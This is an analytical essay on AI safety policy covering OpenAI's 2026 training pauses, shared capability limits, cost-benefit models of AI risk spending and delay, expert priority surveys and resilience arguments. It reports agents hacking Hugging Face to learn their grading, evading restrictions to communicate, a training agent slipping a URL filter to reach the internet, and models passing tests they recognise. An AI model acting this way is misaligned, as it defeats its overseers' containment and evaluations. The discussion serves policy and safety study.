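OpenAI extended the same reasoning to the public. It decided that the safest course was to put AI into many people's hands so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The article also quotes Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both could be true, because wide release exposes flaws that a company busy with its next product may not have time to fix.

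Some people also argue that a cautious developer should stay at the frontier to set norms for others. Developers have begun to copy one another's disclosures, which is some evidence for this. However, a developer gives up much less by copying a disclosure than by slowing down. In the two-team race with *e* at 1, the leader can take full precautions without risking its lead only if that lead is at least 1, which is half the range of capability when μ is 2. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it "highly dubious" that any developer could reliably keep a large advantage over the whole field. A cautious company that joins a race without such a lead may just add another competitor.

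Bostrom considers a less obvious argument for starting a large research effort early, which KIT's map sets out in numbered steps. People will not prepare seriously for superintelligence until broad sectors of society take it seriously, and that will not happen until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will also take longer, because the supporting technology is less advanced, so starting early gives society more time to prepare. This argument was reasonable in 2014, and public concern has grown along with the technology. But the large effort has now begun, and speeding it up would shorten the time for preparation.

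The objection companies raise most often is that if one developer holds back, others will take the lead. This follows directly from the race model, and it is a strong objection to a long pause by a single company. It is much weaker against a short pause or a limit that every leading developer accepts. In 2026 OpenAI tried a short pause and proposed a shared limit.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern. OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical'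 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The second began after an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had relied on the assumption that the model could not access the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further gaps by attacking it. It resumed on 1 October.

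During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The September incident showed that such a document is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. But writing the assumptions down helped OpenAI identify which one had failed, and the company treated that failure as a reason to stop.

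OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take about ten more in that time. The 35 seconds start with the order, so the system does not shorten the time people need to notice a problem.

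These pauses did put safety ahead of capability. It was also unusually clear when they could end, because engineers can find a gap in a filter, close it and test the repair. Engineers cannot yet say what would count as finishing the research on whether a model behaves well when it believes nobody is watching. A developer that paused until that research was finished might have to stop for years. OpenAI says that even the September pause, which lasted less than two weeks, came "at a real competitive cost".

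### Limits that several developers would share

In September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that if developers could not meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, safety should take priority. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if a developer did not.

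In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as accepting that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the race model, this information makes things worse. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and developers can hardly keep to a shared limit if nobody knows how capable the others' systems are.

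Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after its initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also considered it easy to game and expected a limit on it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would be bad for safety, because reinforcement learning can teach models reward hacking.

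Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to a world in which developers put all their effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict. In its present form, the proposal would slow capability progress but not pause it. A workable version would also need to measure finished models, including what they can do as agents.

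Another option is to keep the strongest models inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Calls for an outright prohibition go further. The report relies on insiders, and "many" could be a small share of the staff, but these people have unusually good access to the evidence.

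Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does not delay capability research. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and the agent that reached the chatbot service in September was still in training. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

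Even developers that want to slow down together face a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown could look much like such an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would allow talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

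Pachocki's version of the proposal may be easier to defend, because each developer would adopt the limits individually. Companies that independently make the same choice have not made an agreement, but the subscribers dispute whether these companies acted independently. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

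A law that bound every leading developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements for the few laboratories with the most capable systems. But an American law would not bind developers in China, and Lehane also wants compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

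## How much to spend and how long to wait: the cost-benefit estimates

A government that required AI developers to slow down or stop would be trading money and time for safety. Governments routinely make such trades when they set rules for roads and medicines, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied the same cost-benefit methods to AI.

### What a 1% risk is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from that figure. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, this is $5,000 a year, close to Jones's figure of 5% of GDP. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality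 risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

The 5% is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending removes only part of it. People divide their income between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*, and the risk of extinction falls as *x* rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and *a* is how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend satisfies

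u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption today. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of safety spending would reduce the risk, V is the value of the life people would have after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. People should keep spending on safety until the two sides are equal.

In the main case the risk is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The dangerous period lasts ten years, which makes *a* equal to 6.93. A remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 122 after subtracting the ten years and discounting. With Jones's assumption about how fast extra consumption loses its value, the condition becomes

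e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − x)² = 4.23(1 − x)²

Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

### A problem with the units

This answer does not fit the rest of the paper. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of sacrifice, although the sacrifice lasts ten years. Counting all ten years divides the return on each dollar by ten, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety instead of $4.23, and the optimal spending is zero.

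The right-hand column below makes this correction. The last two rows apply the same formula to higher risks than Jones uses in his individual cases.

| Case | Share of GDP to spend each year, as the formula stands | With all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
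| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These runs use the same formula, so they probably overstate the best amount too.

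In both columns, the answer depends mainly on the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With those figures, the budgets are very large even after the correction. At a risk of 1%, the case for spending a large share of GDP is much weaker than the paper suggests.

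A smaller programme is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would have to save 100,000 Americans on average to break even, which means cutting the risk by 0.03 percentage points. The main case implies a cut of only about 0.01 points, so the programme is not worth its cost if only American lives count. But extinction would kill everyone, and a cut of 0.01 points would save about 900,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, at roughly $1.1 million each.

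Apart from one row in the table, these figures give no weight to later generations. Shulman and Thornley deliberately make the same choice in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by standard cost-benefit analysis. An argument based on the vast number of future people, they say, would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which democratic governments could not accept.

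### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total of spending on AI safety research. AI companies do not report what they spend, and adding up grants can count the same dollar twice, once when a donor gives it and again when a research group announces it. The available figures are still good enough to compare with Jones's.

The philanthropic adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its published total then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a pace of about $350 million a year. The bulletin also reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. At that pace and with those plans, the three would provide nearly half a billion dollars in 2026. Public grants can be far smaller. Canada contributed $1 million, for four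 projects, to a British-led programme of alignment research, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, over 600 times what those three funders expect to give. Even if total spending, including the companies', were ten times what they expect to give, it would be less than 0.02% of GDP. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably right, though his model overestimates how much bigger.

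### From AI risk to control and security

Jones's *x* is an amount of money, and his model doesn't specify what the money buys. Someone who accepts his case for spending more on AI risk still needs a separate argument for spending that money on control and security.

Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so Jones's main case assumes, without evidence, that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk. On his curve, the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the hundredth billion. This may underestimate the benefit of early spending in a young field with obvious gaps, such as test environments that turn out to be connected to the internet. It may also overestimate the benefit of spending on problems where researchers have made little progress, such as showing that a system that behaves well in tests will continue to do so.

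The field would also struggle to spend the money. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that the number is growing by 21% a year. It counts organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it probably misses people who do similar work elsewhere. At that rate, there would be about 4,000 people after ten years. Even at $1 million each per year for salary and computing, they would spend $4 billion a year, a small fraction of Jones's $100 billion.

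Large sums are easier to spend on security than on control research, because isolated data centres, specialised chips and guards are expensive and do not require thousands of new alignment researchers. A large budget would therefore tend to go mostly to security, whether or not it was the more urgent problem. Large sums could also be spent on AI systems that do safety research, but few people can check their results.

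The money could also go to other ways of reducing risk. Jones considers two dangers: a superintelligent system that acts against people, and people who use AI to do something terrible, such as designing a lethal virus. Controlling AI systems and guarding their weights would help against both, but so would vaccines and better detection of new diseases, which work whether a person or an AI system made the virus. Suppose another $1 billion would remove 0.002 percentage points of risk if spent on control and 0.003 if spent on preparing for pandemics. The pandemic work should then get the additional money until its advantage disappears, though control would still deserve a large budget.

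Jones's comparison with Covid-19 also supports slowing AI down more than it supports spending on research. Most of the 4% of GDP was output that people gave up by staying at home, rather than money spent on safety. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to accept slower progress, which Jones lists among the possible remedies in his slides.

### Growth against risk

Delay postpones whatever good the technology would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. People should stop when

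v(c) = g/δ

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is now the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American v(c) is about 6, and g/δ is 10, so people should go on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last, v(c) rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which economists usually consider more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5 and they should not start at all.

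In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones suggests that the people making the decision, the entrepreneurs who design these systems, may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

Better medicine greatly increases the risk worth accepting. In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. With the more realistic attitude to consumption, the limit is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer, and 7.1% even if it makes them infinitely rich. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%, because people who already live well gain much more from another century of life than from extra consumption.

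These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. A risk low enough to accept in that choice can still be worth reducing first. Suppose the risk is 20% today and would be 10% after another year of research. Because 20% is below the 29% limit, using AI today is better than giving it up. But at the model's discount and death rates, waiting a year loses only about 2% of the benefits' value, while the chance of surviving to enjoy them rises from 80% to 90%. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for such pauses and shows that economic growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

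### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) stresses the dangers of waiting too long and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

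Like Jones's limits, the 97% compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, p* is 18.6%. At that point another year of research would remove almost two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, most of whom would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

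| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

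In the model, a long wait is best when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly. Waiting achieves nothing without progress on safety, so a pause and a research programme are worth much more together than apart. The best wait is also longer for people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year is 29 years rather than none.

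In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows again. Under that assumption, a pause of a few months to a few years at that stage is often best, and reaching that stage sooner can even be beneficial. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It fits Ord's view that research close to the danger can be better targeted, but it gives little support to slowing capability research now.

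The strategy relies on people learning a lot from the finished system. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe also has an 80% chance of failing each test, so its chance of passing five in a row is only about one in 3,000. But a dangerous system that recognised the tests could pass all five. If testing misleads people in this way, the late pause is less useful, and it becomes more important to research reliable tests beforehand.

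Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delay also depends on superintelligence being the only way to get the cures. He accepts that waiting would do much less harm if medicine improved first. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates have already fallen sharply. Jones's slides raise the related possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If that worked, people could have some of the benefits while they waited for the rest.

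Bostrom does not treat the model as a policy recommendation either. A real pause could come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress more abrupt afterwards. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he estimated that leads in early 2026 were a few months at most, and competition makes developers reluctant to use even that time for precautions.

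### Leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The most common objection is that Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count determines the answer in advance. If the interests of people born later don't count, extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people it kills, all of whom would have died anyway.

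In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but by the paper's standard it does very little harm. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with debts. Both are right about how people behave, but the model fits only people who don't care whether future generations exist, which is very different from caring less about them.

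Bostrom calls the paper's standard one component of a more plausible position. In 2003 he had argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

The best wait depends heavily on this, as a small change to his formula shows. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a wait of eight months. Suppose that later generations together matter nine times as much as the long lives that people now alive could gain, and that later generations would lose everything in a catastrophe but nothing from a delay. The best wait then becomes about 26 years, by which time the risk is close to 1%. It is longer still for people who give later generations more weight than that.

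The 26-year figure assumes that research keeps reducing the risk at the same pace and that nothing else destroys civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) addresses the second assumption by comparing the risk of launching with the background risks that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk, so better safety techniques might simply lead them to launch sooner.

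## Other candidates for first place

A survey of specialists partly answers the question of what Jones should fund. Control does rather better than security, but the survey barely covers the main alternatives to them.

### What specialists rank first

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 technical topics in AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on those topics, to rate the topics they knew. Only 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025.

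For each topic, the researchers rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average scores to rank the 76 topics that had enough ratings.

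| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
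| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| 31 | Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| 58 | Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.2 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 |

Control scores well, especially the monitoring of agents, on which the nine raters largely agreed. Most security topics score high on importance and low on tractability. Access control would tie for third place on importance alone, but the raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. They were probably right, because isolated data centres and special chips are expensive. Security might well have ranked near the top if the survey had been about $10 billion, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend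 larger, longer security programmes.

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and it would have come sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. People also chose which topics to rate, and may have favoured their own. The broad pattern is more believable, with practical testing and monitoring clustered at the top of the list and the theory of machine learning at the bottom.

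O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and social measures, so none of this shows that control deserves priority over everything else. Another 29 topics had too few ratings to rank, including every topic under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of those topics was how to keep AI from concentrating power.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep functioning. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for relying on it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

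Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, people would lose control only if a system turned its capabilities into power and then used that power against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly try to make powerful systems well-meaning, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and tight limits on access. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control. But they deny that such control needs technical breakthroughs, so they reject the premise that researchers must begin work on it long before the systems exist.

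Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that organisations try a technology on small matters before trusting it with large ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores the traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, and AI can also help developers detect it.

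In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is an advertisement or part of a fraud. Email filters and safer browsers can catch the fraud whoever wrote the email.

The researchers who revised Singapore's list of priorities in 2026 came to a similar view because misuse and malfunctions had grown over the previous year. Prevention alone had not been enough, so they gave resilience its own pillar alongside control. The resilience measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing vulnerable software faster and sharing incident reports.

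The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of the argument about gradual trust, with mixed results. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. Yet *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation to find out how they were being graded. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. The harm did not depend on any customer trusting these agents. Gradual adoption, which can protect a hospital from a bad product, does not protect outsiders from a developer's experiments. Still, OpenAI stopped and repaired its systems, much as the owners of the paperclip robot would.

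In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. That one exception is large, and it is exactly the event that worries Christiano and Kokotajlo. Anyone who gives it a 10% chance needs a plan for it, and resilience may not be enough. Resilience suits a cyberattack or a failed power grid much better than a permanent loss of control, because a society can recover only while its people can still act.

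Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early warnings, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyberdefence, would help whatever AI turns out to be. The exceptions they single out are more competition, open release of models, and several regulators instead of one. These would reduce dependence on any single company but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for regulators and competition rules, but not for open release, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

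*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects as "deeply wrong" the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It still supports much of the policy, arguing that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

### Harms already occurring

Some dangers of AI are clear without a theory of superintelligence. Epic, a hospital software supplier, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting what doctors already knew.

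Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is important for these diffuse harms too, a point they felt their essay had not made clear.

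A stronger version of the objection is that worrying about future systems does harm in the present. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language of superintelligence serves to "misdirect public concern" and derails policy. Sinha wrote this after a month in which the Hugging Face incident and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had dominated debate about AI. The argument contradicts an assumption that supporters of early research tend to make, that their work adds to the effort on present harms rather than taking away from it.

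Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

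This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate both or a foundation can fund both. Suppose warnings of catastrophe raise a budget for AI risks from $100 million to $160 million, while the share for work on present harms falls from 70% to 50%. That work would gain $10 million. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, the same fall in share would have meant a loss of $20 million. We can't learn from an experiment with headlines which of these cases is closer to what happens to real budgets.

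The expert survey doesn't settle the question either. O'Brien and colleagues sent out invitations fairly evenly across fields, but specialists in fairness and privacy may have had little reason to answer because the survey defined severe harm as starting at 100 deaths or $10 billion. The lack of ratings for those subjects may therefore not be a sign of neglect.

Many present harms also need enforcement more than research. According to the researchers who revised Singapore's list, experts had predicted some prominent recent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak. They consider the science for dealing with sexual images made without consent fairly mature, and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Moving people out of containment research would do little about that. Present harms and containment compete mainly for the time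 of regulators and lawmakers, and Sinha's complaint has more force there.

Of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, certainty favours work on present harms and extremity favours work on future systems, so the case for either depends on how someone weighs the two. Some research serves both, such as work on testing, since tests gave a false picture of how both the sepsis tool and a model that recognises its tests would behave in use. Perfect control would not prevent some other harms. An AI system that screens out older applicants, for example, may be doing exactly what the employer wants.

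### Who holds control

The usual definition of control does not specify which people should have it. Some critics fear that a perfectly obedient AI would be most dangerous if only a few people controlled it, so solving the control problem could make a different kind of disaster more likely. They reject the unstated assumption that more human control always makes AI safer.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officers to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all 100 go along is about 0.6%. If copies of an obedient AI replace the officers, every copy will comply. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of systems with secret loyalties, which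 serve the person who trained them while appearing to serve everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that "nonproliferation", their name for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, leaves the technology with a few companies. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would usually leave control with a system's users instead of giving it to governments and developers, as nonproliferation does.

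Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for special powers, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

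An AI that nobody controls would be no safer, since it could seize power for itself or for whoever manipulated it. Dividing control is therefore a better reply than abandoning it. Corrigibility helps because a system can refuse an illegal order and still accept being shut down. The system's makers could also let any one of three independent bodies stop it, while requiring all three to approve a change to its goals. If each body independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%. A single corrupt body could still halt the system for bad reasons, which would be serious if a country's electricity depended on it.

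The worry is harder to answer for security. RAND's higher security levels protect model weights by tightly restricting who can use them, which also means that fewer people could notice if the owner used them badly. Outside auditors and records that managers cannot alter would restore some of that scrutiny. But some security work makes coups harder, because measures that stop a foreign spy from tampering with training data would also help stop an executive from planting a secret loyalty in the model.

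This objection changes what counts as good control research more than it changes the case for doing it. A method that makes a system obey whoever has the password solves only part of the problem, and may be worse than nothing if the wrong person has it.

### Prohibition

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent, which is why they don't think research should come first. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would very probably pursue its own goals. They think these would very probably be the wrong goals, which would make building such a system lethal. They think only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent this.

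They expect AI to pass the human level partly because computers can grow in ways that brains cannot. Connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. This comparison makes it hard to believe that AI will stop at the human level, but it is little help in predicting how soon AI will pass it.

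They deny the premise that research can be good enough in time. Someone's view of that premise can determine whether they should prefer research or a campaign for a halt. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of success, and a successful halt removes the danger. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence has a 95% chance of ending in disaster, and that more research would reduce this to 90%, should prefer the campaign, which would reduce it to 66.5%. Someone who starts from 5%, and thinks more research would reduce this to 2.5%, should prefer the research, because the campaign would reduce it only to 3.5%.

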